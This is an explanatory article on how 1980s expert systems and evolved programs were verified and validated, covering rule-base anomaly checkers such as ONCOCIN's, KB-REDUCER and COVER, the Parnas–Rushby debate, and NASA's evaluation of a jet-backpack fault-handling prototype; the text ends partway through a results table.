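# Verification and validation of expert systems and evolved programs in safety-critical uses

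## What were expert systems and evolved programs, and why were they hard to check?

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a computer program that reasons from stored knowledge of a specialised field, usually if-then rules that its builders drew from human specialists. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, list several that were put to practical use. R1, also known as XCON, configured VAX computers for the manufacturer Digital, ONCOCIN helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments, and CLASS supported a bank's decisions on commercial loans. By the late 1980s NASA was studying such programs for cockpits and for its planned space station. Johnson pointed out in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* that many of the systems proposed for the station could kill people if they failed.

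To evolve a program, a computer generates candidates at random, scores them, and makes new candidates from the best ones, repeating the scoring and selection until one scores well enough. The same method can produce an electronic circuit or a physical shape. In each case, no person decides the details of the result.

### A rule base at work

Consider an invented rule base of four rules for the cooling system of an industrial plant:

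1. If coolant flow is low and the pump is running, then the line is blocked.
2. If coolant flow is low and the pump is stopped, then the pump has failed.
3. If the line is blocked, then recommend opening the bypass valve.
4. If the line is blocked and the temperature is high, then recommend shutting the plant down.

A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the current facts, which it holds in a store called working memory. Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe a cycle in which the engine finds every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies, then selects which of them to act on.

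Suppose the sensors report low flow, a running pump and a high temperature. On the first cycle, only rule 1 has all its conditions met, so the engine fires it and adds "the line is blocked" to the facts. On the second cycle, rules 3 and 4 both qualify but recommend different actions. Choosing between them is called conflict resolution. An engine that takes rules in their written order fires rule 3 and recommends the bypass. An engine that picks the more specific rule fires rule 4, which has all of rule 3's conditions plus one more, and recommends a shutdown. If the program stops at its first recommendation, the advice the operator gets depends on the engine as well as the rules and facts, and nobody could predict it by reading the rules alone.

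That run used forward chaining, which goes from facts to conclusions. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts that would support it. To decide whether to recommend a shutdown, it starts with rule 4, which depends on whether the line is blocked. It then goes back to rule 1, and only then requests the flow reading and pump state. The textbook chapter *Control structures for rule-based systems* illustrates the practical advantage with a car that has an electrical fault. Loose wiring is tedious to look for, so the program should request that check only after ruling out a dead battery. Some expert systems also attach a certainty factor to a rule or conclusion, a number for how strongly the evidence supports it.

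### One generation of an evolutionary search

Now suppose the job is to hold the water in a tank at a set level. Each candidate controller consists of two numbers: how far to open the valve for each centimetre of error, and how long to wait before adjusting it again. A simulator runs four candidates for an hour each, with these invented results:

| Candidate | Valve opening per cm of error | Wait | Average error |
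|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 s | 9 cm |
| B | 5% | 10 s | 4 cm |
| C | 7% | 30 s | 6 cm |
| D | 12% | 5 s | 15 cm |

The four candidates are the population, and the fitness function is the score that determines which of them survive, here the average error. Selection keeps B and C and discards the others. Variation then produces two replacements. One combines C's valve setting with B's wait, giving 7% and 10 seconds. The other is a copy of B with its wait randomly changed from 10 seconds to 8. The simulator scores the replacements, and the next generation begins. Practical searches use far larger populations and run for many generations. In genetic programming, the candidates are whole programs, and variation swaps pieces of code between them.

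If the 7% controller is selected, it is because of its score, and there is no specialist who can explain the 7% figure. The score covers only what happened in the simulated hour. If the valve never stuck in simulation, the ability to cope with a stuck valve could not have raised a controller's score.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers divide the checking of a program into verification and validation. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, takes the distinction from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Verification checks a system against its stated requirements, or against stated properties such as consistency. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in its real setting.

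Verification of the cooling rules would find that rules 3 and 4 conflict and that no rule covers a high temperature with normal flow. It would not reveal that opening the bypass on this particular plant deprives another piece of equipment of coolant. O'Keefe and O'Leary attribute the difficulty to the fact that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge. The software can be free of bugs while the model is wrong. Validation matters even more for an evolved controller, because the selected program has already done well on the fitness function, which is the only written requirement.

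Writers in the period used "verification" and "validation" loosely. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, complained that each author redefined the terms. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, treated verification as the part of validation whose tests give a yes-or-no answer.

### Why ordinary software assurance fitted badly

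Conventional assurance depends on documents. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) describes a process in which developers work in phases, each phase ends in a document, and verifiers trace every item in the code back through those documents to a requirement. Builders of expert systems instead mostly worked by showing a prototype to a specialist, hearing what was wrong with it, and changing the rules.

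Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, surveyed 70 people, nearly all of them developers and most of them in aerospace. They found that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements, and 43% of respondents said that prototypes or similar tools had served as requirements. Some interviewees thought that conventional development methods would be disastrous for an expert system.

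Without requirements, testers have no test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is right. Human experts were the obvious substitute, but they disagreed. Rushby describes how Digital accepted R1 for routine use. Digital planned to have 12 experts examine R1's handling of 50 orders. R1 would then be corrected and given 50 new orders every three weeks until the results were good enough. In practice, each round used the last ten orders received, many of them trivial, and the company stopped after five rounds. The evaluators disagreed about the right way to configure a machine. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and altering 40% to 50% of them. Its developer, John McDermott, conceded that by the end of validation R1 had been tested on "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders".

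The last problem, that there were too many cases to test, would have remained even with a perfect panel. Thirty yes-or-no facts give a little over a billion combinations, and testing them all at one a second would take 34 years. Engineers can test a bridge or a motor at a few loads and infer how it behaves at the loads in between. They cannot do this with a rule base because, as Johnson notes, a small change in an input, a certainty factor or the order of firing can change the output drastically. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 63% of respondents named test coverage as a problem, more than named any other. Many of those who tried to exercise every rule never measured whether they had, and they generally tested each rule as if it stood alone. Such tests would pass rules 3 and 4 of the cooling example individually and miss the clash between them.

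Culbert and two colleagues at NASA argued in 1987 that the main trouble was how people developed expert systems, and that a rule base with properly documented requirements might even be easier to check than conventional code. Other work by the later survey team gives this view some support. Kelley and colleagues reviewed 50 distinct verification and validation requirements for space station software and judged that 34 could apply to expert systems with little change. Of the 16 that were difficult or impossible to satisfy, nine were problems with the development process or missing system requirements. That leaves fewer difficulties due to expert systems themselves than the literature of the time often implied, though they include the hard technical problems.

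Missing requirements also had a commercial cause. Rushby quotes a 1987 conference paper by C. J. R. Green and M. M. Keyes that describes a deadlock in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because nobody required it. This was an overstatement, since a Stanford group had built an automatic rule checker for ONCOCIN in 1982, and specialists had already compared the advice of MYCIN, a medical expert system, with that of doctors. Respondents to the NASA survey put 24% of development effort into checking of some kind. But the deadlock describes fairly well the lack of an agreed method that a customer could write into a contract. Gilstrap proposed starting with the customer's side, by having the development method used at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center make written requirements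 compulsory for every high-criticality project.

### Parnas's objection and Rushby's reply

Some engineers thought no amount of checking would help. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American system to stop nuclear missiles. The eight essays he sent with his resignation letter, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), include one on artificial intelligence, which separates two meanings of the term. AI-1 is the use of computers on problems that previously took human intelligence, and Parnas had seen outstanding work of that sort. AI-2 is heuristic or rule-based programming, in which developers ask experts for their rules of thumb and encode the answers.

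He argued against AI-2 first on the grounds that the rules obtained by studying how people work turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Developers then repair the program by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case that the existing rules do not handle. As these additions accumulate, nobody understands the program well enough to predict what it will do. "One never knows when the program will fail", he wrote, and he trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones.

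Parnas described people patching rules by hand as an evolutionary approach to programming. His objection to it applies at least as strongly to evolved programs, because an evolutionary search uses a similar loop of trial and error but no person understands the individual changes.

His evidence was thin. He cited his own disappointment on examining particular claims and a paper describing the VAX configuration program as a maintenance nightmare, but gave no failure counts. The missile shield was also an extreme case, because it had to work the first time and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Users of an advisory program in a factory have years to catch its mistakes. But users cannot always do this. Johnson observed that a pilot in an emergency often has no time to consider how a system reached its conclusion, and Rushby repeated folklore that users either rely on such advice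 completely or ignore it.

Rushby wrote his report at the research institute SRI International for NASA's Langley Research Center, with cockpit aids in mind. He quoted Parnas's passage on heuristic programs in his introduction and did not dispute it. He argued that engineers could still require a great deal of a program whose expertise they could not specify, provided they split up the requirements.

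Rushby first separated out the service requirements, which cover the formats of inputs and outputs, the processing rate, and the explanations the program must supply. These are as precise as the requirements of any other software, and ordinary methods can verify them. The remaining requirements concern competence, which is defined by comparison with human skill, such as diagnosing faults in a machine as well as the factory's experts do. Rushby accepted that these requirements might stay vague. He divided them into desired competence, which is how well the system should perform, and minimum competence, which is the worst performance allowed.

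Rushby's example was AALPS, an SRI expert system that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. A good plan fits a lot of material on board, but an optimum plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. Safety is much easier to check. The aircraft's trim must stay within certain limits at every stage as crews move tanks about inside and drop them by parachute. A separate, conventional program can compute the centre of gravity at each step of a plan and reject the plan if it breaks those limits. AALPS may still propose a mediocre plan that wastes cargo space, but the check stops dangerous plans regardless of how complicated the rules that produced them are. Rushby thought that guarantees of this kind, more than impressive average performance, might determine whether anyone accepted AI software for serious work.

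This answers Parnas only where someone can recognise danger by inspecting the output. People can check a loading plan this way because the physics of balance is well understood and the calculation is short, although it still depends on correct weights. They often can't check a diagnosis this way, because a report that an engine is healthy looks acceptable whether or not it is true. Rushby remarked that such errors may surface only when somebody strips the engine down or performs an autopsy. He also ended up closer to Parnas than his distinctions might suggest. He recommended, at least for critical applications, abandoning rule-based systems whose rules did not follow from a causal model of how the machine or process works.

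Rushby looked for ways to assess desired competence that were cheaper than panels of experts, such as comparing an expert system with a weighted sum of the same input data. He cites a study of hailstorm forecasting in which researchers fitted such formulas to the judgements of seven human forecasters. On 75 storms, six of the seven formulas did better than an expert system built for the task. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system did slightly better than the best formula, with a skill score of 0.38 against 0.36. A developer has little reason to verify a rule base that cannot clearly beat a weighted sum.

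Johnson's research plan at Langley adopted the division between desired and minimum competence and added a ranking by severity. Developers were to write down what the system must do and must never do, rate each statement by the harm that would result if it proved false, and reserve formal proof for preventing the worst harms, such as crashing the aircraft. The scheme does not depend on the program having rules. In an evolutionary search, the fitness function measures desired competence. An engineer can separately impose a hard limit on the winning design, without knowing why the design works, if the limit can be computed from the design or its output.

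## How can a program find contradictions and gaps in a set of rules?

A program can find some faults in a rule base without test cases or written requirements. If two rules prescribe different doses of a drug for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong, and a program can detect the conflict without knowing the right dose. In 1982 the Stanford team behind ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser, used this idea to build what Preece calls the first known verification tool for expert systems. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain how it worked in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*.

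Earlier Stanford tools, such as TEIRESIAS, helped an expert trace a wrong answer back to the rules that caused it, which required a working system and a case it had got wrong. The ONCOCIN checker needed only the rules, so the team could run it on an unfinished rule base before the inference engine was ready.

### Checking the Cytoxan doses

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. Each of its rules sets one quantity, such as the current dose of a drug, and has a context that lists the drugs or drug combinations it covers. Rule 75, for example, covers every drug in the combinations MOPP and PAVe. If the patient is starting the first cycle after an aborted one, and the blood counts give no reason to lower the dose, the rule sets the dose at 75% of the previous dose.

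The checker sorts the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, and it handles each group separately. For each group it collects the conditions that the rules mention, lists every combination of their values, and works out which rules succeed in each combination. It looks for four problems:

- **Conflict:** two rules succeed in the same situation and give different results.
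- **Redundancy:** two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other succeeds whenever it does.
- **Missing rule:** a situation needs a result and no rule supplies one.

The published example has seven rules for dosing Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, within a drug combination called CVP. The rules depend on three conditions, each with two possible values, so there are eight combinations.

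| Combination | Blood counts allow a full dose | First treatment cycle | First cycle since significant radiation | Rules that succeed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80, 76 (default) | none |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667, 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76 (default) | none |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82, 76 (default) | none |
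| C6 | no | no | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | 76 (default) | none |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing rule |

In C6, the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose. Rule 69 includes this reduction, but rule 600 gives the smaller of the previous dose and 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, with no reduction. ONCOCIN stops trying rules once one has set a quantity, so the dose would depend on which rule it tried first. In C2, rules 667 and 67 give the same dose, 250 milligrams per square metre, reduced for the counts. In C4 and C8, the counts again call for a reduction, but no rule gives a dose. The checker can draft the missing rule in English, with the dose left blank, for the specialist to complete or reject.

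All four findings are in rows where the blood counts are too low for a full dose, so a tester who tried only patients with healthy counts would have missed them.

Rule 76 raises the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre whenever the counts allow a full dose. It therefore succeeds alongside rule 80 in C1 and rule 82 in C5, and gives a different dose from either. The checker reports no conflict because rule 76 is a default rule. ONCOCIN tries rules that define a value first, then normal rules, and uses defaults only if all of those fail. If the checker had not taken this order into account, it would have raised two false alarms in a table of eight rows. But rule 76 also fills C3 and C7, so if the oncologist had forgotten a special rule for either, the checker would not have detected the gap.

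Suwa and colleagues gave no count of the errors they found, but reported that the checker suggested rules the oncologist had overlooked. Conflicts and duplicates generally arose because a rule had the wrong context and so was put in the wrong table. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no quantities were different values of a single quantity. The specialists also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

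As with exhaustive testing, every extra condition multiplies the number of cases. A table with *n* conditions of *m* values each has *m*^*n* rows, or 2^*n* if each condition has two values. ONCOCIN's tables stayed manageable because its contexts divided the rules into small groups, but many rule bases can't be divided this way. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) mention two of their own rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same quantity. Nearly all the rules in each would go into one table.

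### Four families of anomaly

The first checkers used informal definitions that varied from tool to tool, so it was hard to tell what each could find. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, replaced these definitions with ones written in logic. They treat each rule as a true statement and ignore the order in which an engine would fire the rules.

In their definitions, a semantic constraint is a set of statements that cannot all be true at once, such as "the patient is male" and "the patient is pregnant". An environment, *E*, is a set of inputs that breaks no such constraint. A goal is a conclusion the system is meant to output. Let *R* stand for the rule base and Inf(*R*, *E*) for everything that follows logically from the rules and those inputs. The examples below use the four cooling rules from the previous section, with an extra rule where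 needed.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example in the cooling rules |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing rule *r* changes nothing: Inf(*R*, *E*) = Inf(*R* − {*r*}, *E*) for every *E* | A new rule recommends the bypass when flow is low and the pump is running. Rules 1 and 3 already lead to that. |
| Ambivalence | For some *E*, Inf(*R*, *E*) contains every statement in some semantic constraint | Engineers declare that the bypass and a shutdown are incompatible. Low flow, a running pump and a high temperature lead to both. |
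| Circularity | For some *E*, rule *r* can fire if its own conclusion is added to *E*, but not from *E* alone | A new rule infers a blocked line from the recommendation to open the bypass. With normal flow, each could follow only from the other. |
| Deficiency | For some *E*, Inf(*R*, *E*) contains no goal | A high temperature with normal flow leads to no recommendation. |

Duplicate and subsumed rules are special cases of redundancy. Conflicting rules, such as rules 600 and 69, are a special case of ambivalence, which also covers conclusions that only a specialist would know are incompatible.

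EVA, a set of checking tools that Lockheed began building in the mid-1980s, tests whether a rule is redundant by removing it, assuming its conditions hold, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. In the table's example, it would assume low flow and a running pump, derive a blocked line from rule 1 and the bypass from rule 3, and report the extra rule as redundant.

Preece and Shinghal ran their checker, COVER, on several working systems, including DISPLAN, which planned care for patients in the UK health service. One DISPLAN rule stated that a lucid patient has no problem with mental state. Another made the assessment of mental state irrelevant for lucid patients, and a third stated that an irrelevant category is never a problem. The first rule follows from the other two. The developers had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without fully revising the older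 rules.

DISPLAN also had a circularity that was hard to see in the rules as written. To decide whether an occupational therapist was supporting a patient's mobility, the program had to determine whether the patient needed extra support. That depended on whether any service, including the therapist, was already supporting the patient's mobility.

An anomaly is only a symptom, so deleting the offending rule may be the wrong repair. Suppose one rule infers M from A and B, while another infers M from A alone. The stricter rule is redundant, but Preece and colleagues point out that the broader rule may be missing a second condition, such as C. If so, deleting the stricter rule removes correct knowledge and leaves the faulty rule in place.

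### Contradictions that run through a chain of rules

*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) introduced CHECK, a Lockheed program that extended the ONCOCIN approach to rules for the company's own expert system software. CHECK compares the conditions of every pair of rules, then their conclusions, and records each match, overlap or clash. A base of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs, a manageable number for a computer. CHECK also records which rules feed into which others, and uses this to find circular chains, conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that nothing uses.

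It did not follow chains to look for contradictions, however. According to Preece and colleagues, it reported a conflict only when two rules had identical conditions and opposite conclusions. Consider rule 1 of the cooling plant, here called A, together with three new invented rules:

- **A:** If coolant flow is low and the pump is running, then the line is blocked.
- **B:** If coolant flow is low and the floor is wet, then the line is leaking.
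- **C:** If the line is blocked, then raise the pump pressure.
- **D:** If the line is leaking, then do not raise the pump pressure.

No two of these rules meet CHECK's definition of a conflict. Rules A and B have different conclusions that could both be true. Rules C and D have opposite conclusions, but their conditions differ. Yet if the flow is low, the pump is running and the floor is wet, rules A and C lead to raising the pressure while B and D lead to not raising it.

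A table like ONCOCIN's would show a clash between C and D in the row where the line is both blocked and leaking, but not whether any sensor readings lead to that row. A program has to work back through A and B to find that out.

Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, analyse a five-rule example with the same structure. The contradiction needs three facts at once, so a consistency check passes if any one of them is missing from working memory. In the cooling plant, the check would pass until the floor got wet. Zhang and Luqi conclude that a checker must consider every set of facts that could legitimately arise, not just the facts present when it runs.

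### Tracing conclusions back to inputs

Several tools from the late 1980s could find contradictions and gaps in a set of rules. The best documented is KB-REDUCER, which Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described in *Knowledge-Base Reduction* (1988). For each conclusion, KB-REDUCER computes a label listing the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it.

The program first sorts the rules into levels. Rules that depend only on inputs are at level 0, and every other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on. In the cooling example, A and B are at level 0 and C and D are at level 1. KB-REDUCER then processes the levels in order:

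1. From rule A, it gives "the line is blocked" the label {low flow, pump running}.
2. From rule B, it gives "the line is leaking" the label {low flow, wet floor}.
3. Rule C passes the first of these labels on to "raise the pressure".
4. Rule D passes the other on to "do not raise the pressure".

If several routes led to a conclusion, its label contained several sets of inputs. If a rule's conditions were two intermediate conclusions, KB-REDUCER combined their sets and discarded any that were larger than necessary.

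KB-REDUCER now compares the labels of the two opposite conclusions. If one set of inputs contained the other, the larger set would always produce both conclusions, and the program would report a contradiction. Here neither contains the other, so the program merges the two sets into {low flow, pump running, wet floor} and checks the result against the semantic constraints. If no constraint rules it out, the program reports a potential contradiction.

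KB-REDUCER also uses the labels to find redundant rules. A rule is necessary if it is the only source of some set of inputs in some label, and the program reports all the others as redundant. Given the rules "if P then Q", "if Q then R" and "if P then R", it reports both the second and the third, because each provides a way from P to R. A developer can delete either one but not both. A worse problem in the original version was that its redundancy results depended on the order in which it processed the rules. Ginsberg later published a corrected procedure.

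KB-REDUCER does not check for missing rules, and it cannot assign levels when rules depend on each other in a circle. It also assumes that the engine fires every rule whose conditions hold, so in the original cooling example it would report the clash between rules 3 and 4 even if the plant's engine always chose the more specific rule.

*On the consistency of knowledge bases* (1988) describes COVADIS, a tool Rousset built in France. Preece and colleagues judged its approach to be very close to Ginsberg's. EVA works in the opposite direction. A developer declares a set of incompatible statements, and EVA tries to prove all of them together, assuming whatever inputs the proof requires. If it succeeds, those inputs make the rules contradict each other. EVA has to repeat the search for each declared set, whereas KB-REDUCER finds all the contradictions in one pass.

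COVER also worked backwards from conclusions that the user selected. In DISPLAN, it found a contradiction between two rules about homeless patients. One rule answered "no" to whether the patient would be going home. The other marked every category of the home assessment as irrelevant. "Going home" was one of those categories, so DISPLAN could give it two different values. A reader could easily miss this without checking the list of categories.

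A check this thorough may have to consider a very large number of input sets. Each set may include an input, include its negation or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow up to 3^*n* sets, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg acknowledged that any method guaranteed to find every contradiction must become impractical in the worst case, but argued that this case would be rare because somebody would have to write rules that distinguished between all those combinations.

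Experience partly supported him. KB-REDUCER needed 35,000 sets of inputs and ten hours of processor time to check a base of 570 rules, which is tolerable for a job that can run overnight. Boeing later used an extended version on seven of its own expert systems, and none came close to the worst case. But Preece reports that the developers found the tool very demanding to run and thought it would be more practical if it could check a rule base incrementally.

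Preece and Shinghal estimate the work of following every chain as *b*^*d*, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of three rules give 27 paths and chains of ten give about 59,000. Chain length can therefore matter far more than the number of rules. The five systems Preece and Shinghal examined had short chains, but they noted that five was too few to be representative.

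What a program can find also depends on the form of the rules. *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management* (Glover and Greenberg, 1988) showed that for simple implications, a program can find inconsistencies and circular reasoning in time proportional to the size of the rule base. Rules in full first-order logic can make general statements about any object and the relations between objects, and Zhang and Luqi note that no algorithm can find every inconsistency in every rule base of this kind. KB-REDUCER's original guarantee applied only to propositional rules, which deal with a fixed list of statements.

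COVER let developers choose how much computation to use. Its simplest checks look for problems such as an input that no rule uses or a misspelt conclusion that no other rule recognises, and the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of rules. Comparing pairs of rules takes more computation, and following chains of rules takes the most. It also makes sense to run the checks in that order, because a single pair of conflicting rules causes a separate report for every chain that passes through it. By fixing the pair first, a developer avoids reading dozens of reports with the same cause.

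### Finding gaps without listing every case

Gaps are harder to find than contradictions, because a program cannot compare a missing rule with anything. The ONCOCIN checker looked for them by listing every combination of values. Preece and colleagues considered a base of 162 rules with 16 quantities, each with six possible values. A complete table for it would have 6^16 rows, or about 2.8 trillion.

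COVER reduces the number of combinations to check in two ways. First, it combines only inputs that existing rules or chains connect. Second, it tries small combinations before large ones, and when a small combination leads to no conclusion, it skips the larger ones that contain it. On the 162-rule base, it generated 168,000 combinations. On another, with 144 rules and 49 three-valued quantities, it generated 11,000, whereas a full table would have had about 2.4 × 10^23 rows.

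A small example from the same paper shows how the search works. Three rules classify people at a university:

- Someone who is enrolled and has no degree is an undergraduate.
- Someone who is not enrolled and has a degree is staff.
- Someone who has a degree and teaches is a professor.

COVER checks combinations of enrolment and degrees, and of degrees and teaching, but never of enrolment and teaching, because no rule connects the last two. It correctly reports that the rules do not cover a person who is not enrolled and has no degree.

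It also reports "does not teach" as an uncovered case, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A person who does not teach but is enrolled without a degree is an undergraduate under the first rule. Preece and colleagues argued that without short reports, developers would have to read long lists of specific cases to find a general gap, but they conceded that a short report may leave out relevant details, as this one does.

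COVER checks only combinations of inputs that the rules connect, so it may miss a gap if the developer forgot that two inputs affect each other and wrote no rule connecting them. In the cooling plant, it could miss a dangerous combination of vibration and high pressure because nobody had thought to write a rule about it.

### When a duplicate rule does harm

Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only inconsistency on their list that was certain to be an error. In a system like ONCOCIN, which accepts the first rule that succeeds, two copies of a rule give the same answer as one. But if somebody later corrects one copy and forgets the other, the two will conflict.

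Duplicate rules do immediate harm in systems that add up evidence. MYCIN, the medical expert system, used the formula *x* + *y*(1 − *x*) to combine two positive certainty factors, *x* and *y*, for the same conclusion. If a rule supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.6, a second copy of the rule raises the total to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a third raises it to about 0.94, without any new evidence about the patient.

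Subsumed rules can cause the same double counting, because both rules succeed whenever the stricter one does. But experts sometimes write such rules on purpose. A specialist might write one rule that gives moderate support for a diagnosis when the patient has a fever, and another that adds a little more when the patient has a fever and a rash. A checker cannot determine whether the overlap is a mistake or the intended way to weigh the rash.

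The more thorough checks did not cover systems with certainty factors well. Preece and colleagues excluded certainty factors from their definitions because they had no well-defined logical meaning. EVA had limited support for them and could detect when combined evidence led to conflicting conclusions, such as an 80% certainty of high risk alongside a 90% certainty of low risk.

The effect of overlapping rules may also depend on the inference engine. In a Bell Canada system for diagnosing telephone equipment, one rule applied when four particular alarms were on, and recommended replacing two circuit cards at each end of a line. Another required only three of those alarms and recommended replacing one card fewer. The developers had put the four-alarm rule first, and their engine took rules in written order, so the system gave the intended advice. COVER reported the overlap because the rules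 themselves didn't specify the order. Preece and Shinghal suggested adding "and the fourth alarm is off" to the broader rule, which would have made the order irrelevant. The developers kept the rules as they were because such additions would have made them more complicated.

### What the checker has to be told

A checker processes symbols and has no built-in information about the patients or pumps they represent. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples of combinations that a complete table would include needlessly. Pregnant men are impossible by definition, and alcoholic infants are ruled out by circumstance, but only someone who knows the field can tell the program to skip them.

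*Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, describes two rules: anything new and big is expensive, and anything broken and big is not expensive. The rules contradict each other only for something that is new, big and broken. EVA was designed to ask the developer during checking whether such a thing could exist. If the answer was no, EVA would store it as a constraint and use it in later checks.

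A wrong constraint would hide a real fault. In the cooling plant, an engineer might reasonably declare that a line cannot be blocked and leaking at the same time. The checker would then not report the contradiction between rules C and D. But pressure behind a blockage can burst a joint, and the program would then recommend both raising the pressure and not raising it. Constraints therefore need as much review as the rules, and a system can test them in operation by raising an alarm whenever its inputs violate one.

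Names cause a similar problem. If one developer writes "sub" and another writes "submarine", a checker treats the two names as unrelated and misses any contradiction between the developers' rules. EVA let developers declare synonyms and specify that one class belongs to another, so that it could apply rules about ships to submarines.

Some apparent gaps are cases that cannot arise because of the order in which a system asks questions. COVER reported that the Bell Canada system had no rule for a case in which a fuse had not blown but the answer to a later question, about replacing the fuse, was yes. The system would never ask about a replacement if the original fuse was intact. The developers could see this at once, but COVER had no access to the order of the questions.

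### Rules written in prose

Companies now write rules in ordinary language for language models, and these rules can conflict too. Suppose a bank instructs its customer-service model to tell customers everything about their own accounts and never to reveal a fraud investigation. If a customer asks why her account is frozen, and the reason is a fraud investigation, both instructions apply and no answer satisfies both, so they conflict in the same sense as rules 600 and 69.

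The instructions do not list their conditions and possible values, so a program cannot tabulate them directly. Someone must first translate them into logical rules, such as "if a fact concerns the customer's account, disclose it" and "if a fact reveals a fraud investigation, do not disclose it". A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements all true, can then look for a fact that meets both conditions. It would find one unless a constraint ruled it out.

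The result depends on how the instructions are translated for the solver. If "everything" means everything the bank's staff may disclose, the first instruction already excludes investigations and there is no conflict. The solver can check only the reading it receives, but the model may act on a different reading of the prose. If no reasonable reading satisfies both instructions, the bank can decide which takes priority, much as ONCOCIN ranked normal rules above defaults. If only some readings conflict, the bank needs to reword the ambiguous instruction.

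Other instructions conflict only in degree. "Be thorough" and "be brief" conflict in almost every answer, but neither fails at a fixed length, so a translator who sets a limit of 200 words adds a rule the author never wrote. Gaps are even harder to detect. A general instruction to be helpful covers every case that the specific ones omit, just as rule 76 filled C3 and C7, so a search for missing rules will find nothing, even in situations the author never considered.

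## What did NASA find when it checked its rule-based and autonomous software?

Most of the checkers in the previous section read rules without running them. Engineers also ran two NASA programs, or searched models of them. One was a prototype for handling faults in an astronaut's jet backpack. The other, the Remote Agent, controlled a space probe in May 1999. In both, the worst fault depended on the order in which the computer did things, and thousands of test runs failed to expose it.

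### The Manned Maneuvering Unit

The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with small gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the Space Shuttle. It had two sides, each with its own control electronics, nitrogen tank and 12 thrusters. The sides normally worked together, but if the electronics on one side failed, the other side could run all the working thrusters in a backup mode. If the backup also failed, the Shuttle had to fetch the pilot. Pilots diagnosed faults by hand, which restricted how NASA could use the unit.

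McDonnell Douglas built a prototype expert system to take over this job and reported on it in 1988. The prototype had 104 rules written in CLIPS, a forward-chaining rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Rushby and Crow (1990) examined it for NASA's Langley Research Center in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. The prototype's developers handed over the code knowing that the evaluation might be critical. They had built the system as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively, so it probably still contained faults to find.

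The prototype detected faults by looking up which thrusters a command should fire. For example, a command to pitch in the positive direction should fire two thrusters on side A, labelled B1 and F3, and none on side B. If the electronics ordered anything else, the program marked that side as suspect. It then tested the suspect side in backup mode, then the other side. If both passed, it chose the side that had not caused the alarm. If only one passed, it chose that one, and if neither did, it prompted the pilot to call for help. The lookup table took up 73 of the 104 rules and the recovery procedure 14. The rest printed messages or dealt with the tanks and thrusters.

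Rushby and Crow had hoped to test Rushby's idea of minimum competence, the worst performance that a customer will allow. They proposed four such requirements for any fault-handling system: catch every fault of a stated class, raise no false alarms, leave the equipment in a safe state, and never create a danger while testing. Even before anyone ran the recovery procedure, it seemed doubtful that it met the last requirement. They thought that in the real backpack, electronics that had failed in normal mode would almost certainly fail in backup mode too, yet the prototype gave the suspect side control of the thrusters first. Trying the healthy side first would have been safer, and would often have made it unnecessary to test the suspect side. A program that compares rules with each other cannot find this kind of mistake, because the rules correctly carry out a procedure that is wrong for the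 hardware.

### Eleven classes of input

Twenty-four thrusters, each either on or off, have about 16.8 million possible combinations for every command. To make testing manageable, Rushby and Crow divided the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike. If all members of a class succeed or fail together, one test per class is enough.

They divided the inputs once according to the documentation, which is the basis of functional testing, and once according to the routes that inputs take through the code. Combining the two divisions gave 11 classes. They tested seven exhaustively, using a generator that produced thousands of cases, and tried two to five cases in each of the other four. The program failed in four of the 11 classes.

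| Input | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 1 | The program looped forever |
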